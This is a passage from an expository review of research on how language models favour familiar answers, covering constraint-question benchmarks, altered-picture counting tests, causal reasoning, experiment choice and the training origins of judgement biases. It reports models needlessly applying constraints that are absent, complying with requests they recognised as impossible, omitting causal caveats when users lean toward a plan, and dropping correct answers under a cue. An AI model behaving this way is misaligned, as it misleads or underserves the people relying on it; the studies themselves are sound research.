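Ordinary accuracy thus overstates a model's performance whenever the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. This was true of all ten models that Li and colleagues tested on the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 100% on ordinary accuracy to 91% on selectivity, and from first place to fourth. GPT-5.4 fell from 92% to 81%, while the human raters fell only from 96% to 93%. Four models beat the raters on ordinary accuracy, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowly beat them on selectivity. The human scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

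Needless caution was about equally common for every kind of constraint, but missed constraints were concentrated in the car-wash type, where the average p_A was 0.73, compared with 0.92 or more elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) answered every car-wash question correctly when the constraint applied, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The tests date from July 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

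An association between short distances and walking explains the missed constraints reasonably well, but it cannot explain the needless caution, which is the opposite error. Some models may have learned from the viral question that "drive" is the clever answer. Li and colleagues say the question may have inflated p_A, but they did not determine where the caution comes from.

### Prompts that seemed to fix the fault

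Early attempts to fix the error tested only the version where the constraint applies. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never said "drive". When told to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it said "drive" 17 times. When instead given facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it said "drive" only 6 times. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the 3 failures it had described it as getting the person there.

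A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the same instructions worked in all 100 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) when used alone. Inside the more than 60-line prompt of a real interview-coaching service, they worked in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to other instructions in that prompt, such as one to lead with specifics, which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. In one case, it recommended walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Neither experiment included a trip for which walking was right, so the instructions may have taught the model to consider the car or just made it more likely to say "drive".

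Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 related questions, each with an impossible step, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, hidden among irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, followed by GPT-5.5 (April 2026) with 45.5%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers selected questions that had made a model fail. But the models often failed despite knowing the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues took cases where a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, then asked it about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each of the four models they tested this way gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time.

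They report that GLM-5.1 (2026) complied in 86.2% of the cases where it had recognised the trap, but they exclude the cases where it recognised the trap and refused. Including those lowers the figure to roughly 60%.

Wu and colleagues also found that models avoided many more traps when briefly instructed to check whether the request was feasible. But every question was a trap, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

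Li and colleagues ran the test that these studies lacked, trying three instructions on four models with both versions of all 100 scenarios. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions needed for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model produced a statistically reliable gain, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

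The instruction to list conditions raised GPT-5.4's p_A by 0.004 and its p_R by 0.049, so its selectivity fell by about 0.04. Testing only the first version would have made the instruction look harmless. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, had a far larger effect on DeepSeek R1. The model's p_A barely changed, but it applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

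Not all the evidence is against these prompts. On the researchers' earlier, broader set of 500 questions, listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's score from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both with and without the constraint. That set used looser pairs and free-form answers graded by another model, and Li and colleagues could not say which difference mattered. On the same set, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where the constraint applied, which were the ones the instruction was meant to improve.

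Stating the constraint outright helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct answers by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover. Models that already noticed most constraints had little room to improve.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

The same conflict arises when a model answers questions about a picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail of familiar subjects, such as adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They ran their test, VLMBias, on five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on the check questions about the unaltered pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%.

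To test whether the errors came from familiarity, Vo and colleagues chose the expected wrong answer in advance, such as two legs for the chicken. The bias rate, the share of all answers that matched it, averaged 75.70%, so the models were mostly giving the usual number rather than miscounting at random.

| What the model had to judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of an animal with one leg too many | 2.12% |
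| Rows or columns of an altered game board | 2.26% |
| Elements of an altered logo | 6.13% |
| Stars or stripes of an altered flag | 9.25% |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% |
| Pieces on an altered chessboard | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |

The average of 17.05% includes the illusion questions. Half of these were unaltered, and all were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right half the time by guessing. Without them, the average is about 11%.

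The models seem to take in the images correctly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the internal activity of the models' image-processing part, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The models override this information somewhere between that stage and the answer. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. Writing a subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

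Training frequency only partly explains these errors, because models can apparently take the expected answer from the rest of the picture as well as from facts learned in training. The patterned grids were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The number of shapes in each cell followed from its position, except in one odd cell. For that cell, the models gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.45% of the time.

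Some of the pictures were also hard to read. Accuracy was 0.44% for car logos, which are small in the photographs, and 17.57% for logos on shoes. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%. It is reasonable for a model to rely on its prior when it cannot detect a detail, so part of the bias rate may reflect poor vision rather than a failure to use clear evidence.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then declined. Vo and colleagues call this overthinking, but models may simply write more about the pictures that are hardest for them. GPT-5 and Grok 4, also from 2025, made similar errors in a shorter test.

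### Matched pictures and later models

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made the comparison cleaner in *CounterCount* by creating 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They mostly kept the numbers small, since models count less reliably as the numbers grow, and checked every pair by hand. Majority votes of 25 people per picture were correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, so the changes were easy to see. One person's accuracy would be lower.

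Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the familiar answer. The questions were multiple choice with four options, but guessing did not inflate the results much, since the models still averaged 46.8% on the altered pictures when they had to supply the number themselves.

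Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, both from 2026, did better on altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) also scored below the best open models. Accuracy on normal pictures is therefore a poor measure of whether a model is counting, for the same reason that p_A is a poor measure of whether it has considered the car.

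Scores were higher on CounterCount than on VLMBias, but this does not by itself show progress, because the pictures and questions are different. Larger models usually did better on CounterCount than smaller ones of the same family, except in Gemma 3 (2025). But Vo and colleagues had found that larger models tended to be more biased in two older families.

The models wrongly gave the usual number more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). An extra leg is visible in the picture, but to detect a missing one, a model has to count the remaining legs and rely on that count.

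Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models were recognising the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised the models' accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, as did warning them that some images had been digitally altered. The same warning left people's scores almost unchanged.

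The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the models can do in ordinary use. The researchers also tested four open models with reasoning switched on, allowing more than 16,000 tokens for it. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points when the models had to supply the number. The researchers did not run this test on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

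## Why the likely answer can differ from the causal explanation

In the altered pictures and the car-wash question, the familiar answer was wrong. An accurate association can also mislead when the question is what causes something or what would happen if someone changed it.

### Association and intervention

Suppose air pressure is low on 20% of days. A barometer reads low on 95% of those days and 5% of the others. Storms follow 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. In 1,000 days the barometer gives 230 low readings, of which 190 are correct and 40 are false alarms. Storms follow 133 of the correct readings and 2 of the false ones. The chance of a storm after a low reading is therefore 135 in 230, or about 59%.

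Now suppose someone pins the needle at "low" every morning. The needle no longer responds to air pressure, so a low reading no longer helps predict the weather. Storms still occur on 18% of days (70% of the low-pressure days plus 5% of the rest).

The 59% describes an association, which is how often a storm follows when the barometer happens to read low. The 18% describes the result of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, as an experiment does, instead of observing the value it happens to take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, marks the difference with the word "do":

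$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.59 \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.18$$

Both numbers are correct. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour should use the 59%, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that pinning the needle at "fair" keeps storms away. Likewise, a falling barometer is a poor explanation for a storm, even though it predicts one well.

Pearl also distinguishes counterfactual questions, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the pressure had stayed high. Fokoué sums up association, intervention and counterfactuals as seeing, doing and imagining.

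If storms follow a given barometer reading 59% of the time, a model trained to predict storms from barometer readings minimizes its loss by answering 59%. The loss doesn't depend on whether the barometer causes the storms. For the same reason, a model can learn to rely on a shortcut, such as using the water behind a bird to classify it.

### Why counts fit several causal structures

The 1,000 days give these counts:

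| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 135 | 95 |
| Any other reading | 45 | 725 |

The table alone does not show what causes what. Air pressure may cause both the readings and the storms. But the table would look the same if low readings caused storms, with a storm following 59% of low readings and 6% of the others. It would also look the same if an approaching storm disturbed the instrument, making it read low before 75% of storms and 12% of calm days. If readings cause storms, pinning the needle at "low" raises the chance of a storm to 59%. Under the other two accounts, the chance stays at 18%. A longer record would make the counts more precise but would not show which account is right.

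If the air pressure were also recorded, the counts would show that the reading doesn't help predict storms once the pressure is known, which is evidence against a direct effect of the needle on storms. But the counts would also fit a world, unlike ours, in which the needle controls the pressure and the pressure causes storms. In that world, pinning the needle at "low" would again raise the chance of a storm to 59%.

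The missing piece is knowledge that does not come from the counts. If someone already knows that pressure influences both the reading and the storm, and that nothing else does, the observed data are enough. The method, which Fokoué gives in general form, takes the chance of a storm at each level of pressure *z* and weights it by how common that level is:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = \sum_z P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}, z)\,P(z) = 0.70 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.18$$

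An experiment would give the same answer without that knowledge. One would set the needle at random each morning and count the storms.

### What text adds

Text contains causal knowledge that a table of barometer readings and storms lacks. It includes statements that falling pressure brings storms, manuals for repairing barometers, and reports of experiments in which someone set a variable from outside. A language model trained on such text has this knowledge in its training data, even though the model has never interacted with a barometer. People learn most of what they know about causes in the same way, since few have run a clinical trial.

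This weakens a mathematical argument that some sceptics make. Fokoué holds that any system trained only on observed data, including nearly all current language models, is provably restricted to association. The proof is sound for a table of measurements, but it applies only when there is no additional causal knowledge, and text contains a lot of it. Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, accepts that language models can reproduce causal relations found in their data but says they cannot infer causal structure, and calls this a permanent property of models that generate text one token at a time. Neither argument rules out a model that combines the causal statements it has learned to answer a new question about an intervention, so whether models do this has to be tested.

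Current models can also intervene, as well as observe. A coding agent intervenes when it changes one line of a program and runs it again, and it can use the result in its next step.

Text is an imperfect source because people assert false causes, describe mere correlations in causal language, and write more about causes that interest them.

### The sceptical case

*The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. Their example is letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They argue that machine learning is limited to description and prediction because it posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws, and that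 its predictions will therefore always be "superficial and dubious".

They also write that such programs cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. That claim was already doubtful for everyday events, because *Event knowledge in large language models* had reported a few months earlier that models tell the two apart quite well.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case, which concerns abduction. This is the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible causes. A sprinkler could have wet the lawn too, so the person weighs the explanations and tentatively accepts the one that best accounts for the evidence.

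Floridi and colleagues argue that language models produce text with this structure without doing the reasoning. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then settle on the battery. They say it does this because people who write about cars do the same, and that it doesn't check its explanations against the world. They expect this to work well when the best explanation is also the usual one. When the combination of symptoms is unusual, they expect a model to stay with a more obvious diagnosis, which is the effect of a strong prior.

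Parts of their position are hard to test. When a model beats people on a reasoning task, they suggest that it has seen many similar examples, and when a model checks its answers with outside tools, they take this as confirmation that it cannot check them alone. But they do make one prediction, that models may fail where people adapt if a problem is unlike anything in the training text.

### The likeliest explanation and the one that explains most

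Part of the dispute is about what "best" means. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is most probably true given the evidence, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power" is almost certainly correct but explains next to nothing. A conspiracy theory can tie together dozens of odd facts and still be very improbable.

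Choosing by probability alone also favours vague explanations. "Something in the atmosphere caused the storm" must be at least as probable as "low pressure caused the storm", because it is true whenever the more specific claim is. But the specific claim names something a forecaster can measure.

Chomsky and colleagues rely on a similar contrast. They quote the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that science seeks powerful and highly improbable theories. Aristotle thought that apples fall because the earth is their natural place, which only raises the question of why it is. They say Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time is far less probable but explains why apples fall.

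This criticism of language models confuses two kinds of probability. A bold theory is improbable before anyone tests it because it could be wrong in many ways. Once it has passed its tests, it can be both likely to be true and a good explanation. A language model learns the probability of text rather than of theories. Physics books often state that mass bends space-time, so a model that gives the most probable continuation of a physics text will often give Einstein's explanation.

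Frequency imbalance therefore does harm only when the explanation people usually write down differs from the one the evidence supports or the one that explains the most. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh evidential support against explanatory power. As Floridi and colleagues recount, some regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' rule, while Igor Douven argues that a good explanation deserves more confidence than the rule assigns it. Without an agreed standard, nobody can score a model on the explanatory power of its answers. Most experiments test whether models identify causes correctly, which is a simpler question.

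### How often the training text states a cause

The main reply to the sceptics began with a 2023 study by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study found GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods at identifying causal relations in several public data sets. A statistical method looks for patterns in columns of numbers, while the language model is given the names of two variables and outputs whether one causes the other. The model's advantage comes from what people have written about those variables.

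That makes it useful, but it's unclear how much of the success came from memory. Kıcıman's team also found that GPT-4, given part of a table from one of the data sets, could reproduce 61% of the rest. Other researchers have called language models "causal parrots" for this reason.

Feng and colleagues could examine the question directly because they used two models with public training text, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 7 billion parameters. They searched the text for sentences of the form "A causes B". Correct relations appeared on average 12 times as often as incorrect ones. For example, OLMo's training text contained "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

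The models were generally more accurate about relations that appeared more often. On one task, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 for OLMo and 0.40 for BLOOM. These figures are based on a few group averages, which usually show a stronger correlation than individual relations do. Common causal relations may also be easier for reasons other than their frequency.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues removes that second doubt. They made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times each, and fine-tuned OLMo on these documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. They then kept each correct relation at 1,000 insertions and added reversed or negated versions. The more of these they added, the less often the model affirmed the correct relation. So the frequency of a causal statement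 affects whether a model repeats it, as with other facts.

Frequency does not fix the answer, however. Rain may cause flooding in a monsoon and not in a drizzle over good drains. For 100 well-established relations, the researchers described circumstances that weaken each one and asked again whether it held. GPT-4o answered "yes" 98% of the time without the description and 60% of the time with it. Llama 3 8B went from 88% to 14%. Both models were using the prompt, although GPT-4o's 60% may mean that the familiar relation often won anyway. (A weakened relation can still hold, so not every "yes" was a mistake.)

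### Judging a treatment that does nothing

Another kind of test gives the model the data and asks it to judge the cause. Psychologists measure the contingency between a treatment and recovery as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{untreated})$$

If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients do too, ΔP is zero, and the data give no reason to think that the treatment works. People often believe it works anyway. This error is called the illusion of causality and is closely related to illusory correlation.

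*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 scenarios in which ΔP was zero. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients and recorded who took the treatment and who recovered. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (it did nothing) to 100 (it was totally effective). GPT-4o mini's average rating was 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 33. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did so 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

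The models rated invented treatments, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", slightly higher than real ones, so they were not simply recalling which medicines work. A general expectation that treatments help could explain this, and the models might well have learned it from medical text, but the study did not investigate the cause.

The size of the illusion is uncertain. The right answer was 0, the bottom of the scale, so every error counted as a false belief in the treatment, and Carro and colleagues point out that models may avoid extreme ratings. Some scenarios also had few patients. If 4 of 10 treated patients and 4 of 10 untreated patients recover, the drug may still be moderately useful, and a doctor who expected it to help could reasonably rate it above 0, although this does not justify an average rating of 76.

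More importantly, no scenario contained a treatment that worked, so the test could not distinguish a model that ignored the counts from one that read them but rated generously. Testing only trips that require the car has the same weakness. Carro and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce causal language without understanding it. That conclusion is too broad for their results, which are good evidence only that three models from 2024 judged these data badly when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

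### Reasoning from causes stated in the prompt

When a prompt states the causes, most models follow them more strictly than people do. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on questions about one effect with two independent causes.

The wet lawn has this structure. Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 30% of nights regardless of the weather, and that either one always wets the lawn. On seeing a wet lawn, one should put the chance of rain at 59%. If the sprinkler turns out to have been on, the chance falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. If it was off, rain is certain. This is called explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measure it by the difference between the last two cases:

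$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler off}) - P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler on})$$

The value here is 0.7. On the study's own questions, the students averaged only about 0.1, and most models averaged much higher. Those questions gave no base rates, so there was no single correct value, but people are known to explain away too little.

The other pattern concerns someone who has not seen the lawn. Learning that the sprinkler was on should not change their estimate of the chance of rain, because the two are independent. People often let one cause affect their estimate of the other. Most of the models did not, but a minority made the same error.

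These results are evidence that models do more than repeat associations. Rain and sprinklers are both associated with wet lawns, so a model relying on association alone would tend to judge one more likely when the other is mentioned. In some versions, Dettki and colleagues also replaced the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", whose causes no training text could have stated. The overall pattern was the same across the experiments. Adding irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

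Following stated causes is different from finding them, though, and following them strictly has a drawback. The students seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned, such as a neighbour's hose, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The students' approach may often be wiser in the real world.

Longer passages also seem to be harder. *METER* (2026) tests causal questions about a given text and excludes questions that models can answer without the text. Irrelevant details easily misled the models when identifying causes, and their answers to harder causal questions often departed from the text.

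### Causal caution

A model may be able to recognise weak causal evidence and still not mention it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six business scenarios whose data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but this might only be because firms already trying to cut meetings adopted the agents. One prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, and the other presented the same data and asked for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as reverse causation or the lack of a control group.

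| Model | Cautious when asked to examine the data | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

In a second run of the advice prompts, Okumura added a reminder that asked the models only to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". It mentioned no particular flaw in the data, so the models must have been able to find the flaws themselves.

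Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge another firm's results. In the other five scenarios, the user already leaned towards a course of action, for example asking how to present the benefits at a meeting, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results, and the comparison is between one scenario and five, so the wording may not fully explain it.

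The contrast in the table comes partly from the prompts, since only the academic one asked for causal scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with 90% of the scores, but all 50 were advice from Claude Opus 4.7. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by scoring errors.

The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about causes. Models that can list confounders (outside factors that influence both variables) when reminded to have some ability to tell correlation from causation. But a manager who asks for a proposal will usually get one that treats the correlation as a cause. Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness is responsible, but has not tested this.

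### Choosing experiments

Experiments are interventions, so a system that chooses them well does more than notice correlations. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. They wrote the problems from scratch and required that no solutions exist online. The system under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent did all the programming, so coding skill did not affect the comparison.

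They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each problem, and took the best expert attempt on each as the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The main measure compares how much of this time each side needed to reach the same result:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}$$

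Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experimental computing that the best expert did. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. Each prediction is about an intervention, since the model must predict the score that follows a particular change. Random variation between runs sets a minimum error that no prediction can get below. Models have reached an error about halfway between that minimum and the error from guessing that the score will stay the same.

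After this, it is hard to defend Boisnard's claim that language models by construction cannot infer causal structure, or Fokoué's that they are restricted to association. The models had to work out which changes improved a result on problems whose answers were not in the training text. This evidence also counts against the forecast by Chomsky and colleagues that machine predictions will always be superficial. It is less of a problem for the thesis of Floridi and colleagues, who had allowed that outside systems can supply the checking, because the test results came from outside the model. But the models did more than supply plausible candidates, since they also chose what to check and revised their plans afterwards.

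TasteVal does not score explanations, and a researcher or a model can find out that a change works without knowing why. The problems also came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid this score on four problems, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although that is too few problems to be sure of the drop.

Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Mistaking a chance difference for a real effect is similar to believing that an ineffective treatment works.

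None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result is not good evidence that models only recombine what they have read. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one.

The models did not have to choose which problems were worth studying. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice by comparing AI research proposals with papers that researchers later published. When a proposal and a paper did not match, experts judged the AI proposal less feasible and less likely to succeed. However, the papers had an advantage because they described completed work.

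## Which stage of training produces human-like judgement biases

An irrelevant number or a change of wording can sway a language model's answers, just as it can sway people's judgement. A model might learn these biases from its pretraining text, or only later, when developers fine-tune it to follow instructions. Frequencies in the pretraining text can be the original cause only if the model learns the biases during pretraining.

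### Turning a psychology experiment into a prompt

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number mentioned earlier. Psychologists test for it by asking two groups the same question and mentioning a number to only one of them. Researchers test a language model the same way by sending it two prompts, a control without the number and a treatment with it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give an example in which a quality manager at a semiconductor company must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The control asks "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and offers levels from 0% to 100%. The treatment asks the same thing, but only after the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" If the model answers 50% to the control and 70% to the treatment, its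 score, in simplified form, is

$$\frac{70-50}{\max(70,\,50)} = 0.29$$

Scores run from −1 to 1. They are positive when the answer moved in the same direction as people's answers, and negative when it moved in the opposite direction.

The two framing prompts describe the same facts differently, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem. The control has the same structure but uses made-up words such as "zint" and "thade", so nobody has prior beliefs about the conclusion.

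The right answer should be the same in both versions of these pairs, so a perfect model scores 0, rather than 1 as in the car-wash pairs, where the right answer changed. A model whose answers have nothing to do with the question also scores 0, so this score can't distinguish it from a perfect model.

### Higher scores after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers had fine-tuned on instructions paired with good responses. One test was for the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The belief-bias scores below measure how much more often a model correctly rejects an invalid argument when the conclusion is unbelievable than when the words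 are made up.

| Model family | Certainty effect, pretrained | Certainty effect, fine-tuned | Belief bias, pretrained | Belief bias, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

(The fine-tuned GPT-3 also had training on human ratings.)

Fine-tuning seems to create the biases, but the pretrained models' low scores are hard to interpret. In another test, pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Across three versions of GPT-3, belief-bias scores rose along with accuracy on the logic problems, so part of the increase may come from models starting to respond to the content at all. When the prompt began with a few unrelated questions that showed the answer format, pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the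 fine-tuned version's, while the other pretrained models' scores stayed low.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had originally fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's had used Flan. The researchers tested the models for 32 biases, most of them in 200 different business scenarios.

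They repeated each fine-tuning three times with different random seeds, which control chance factors such as the order of the examples. Across the three seeds, OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias (favouring whatever is already in place), although its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 45% or 46% every time. Averaging over the seeds helped, but the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. A bias score from a single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about its training data.

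The swap itself is easiest to follow for one bias on which the two original models differed. This is how much more often a model accepts a valid argument when its conclusion is believable than when the words are made up. The developers' version of OLMo scored −0.32 and T5's scored 0.50. The researchers' own versions, averaged over three seeds, came out as follows:

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
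|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the dataset made almost no difference, while changing the pretrained model reversed the sign.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretrained base were 1.18 apart on average, while those with different bases were 1.33 apart. The average was 1.24 for models with the same instruction dataset and 1.28 for models with different ones. The researchers also used a standard measure of how well groups separate, on which 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap. It was 0.10 when they grouped models by pretrained base and 0.03 when they grouped them by dataset. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of dataset. But 0.10 is low, so "primarily shaped by pretraining" is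 more accurate as a comparison of the two causes than as a description of any single model's biases.

Six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result. This is useful because Llama 2 and Mistral are the same size and similar in design, whereas OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text.

The experiment shows which stage produces the biases, but not whether the frequency of biased judgements in the training text causes them. The swap changes the pretrained model's text, vocabulary, architecture and data filtering together. Testing frequency would require pretraining the same model on texts that differ only in how often biased judgements appear. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining on different texts but judged it too costly, and they say that the mechanism remains "underspecified".

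Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of human behaviour and then tested the models' own choices. The models showed loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) even when the report called it a bias, and the effect was stronger when the report described a larger one. These reports were in the prompt, not the training data, but if pretraining works similarly, models might learn cognitive biases partly from the large literature that warns people about them.

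### How both findings can be true

The two studies by Itzhak's group are consistent if pretraining determines which biases a model is disposed to and fine-tuning determines how strongly they appear. Research on a related fault supports this explanation. A cue such as "I think the answer is B" can make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced the effects of four kinds of cue to largely the same few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. These heads already played this role in pretrained models. Fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a cue, was enough to activate them in chat format, and later reinforcement learning nearly always strengthened the effect.

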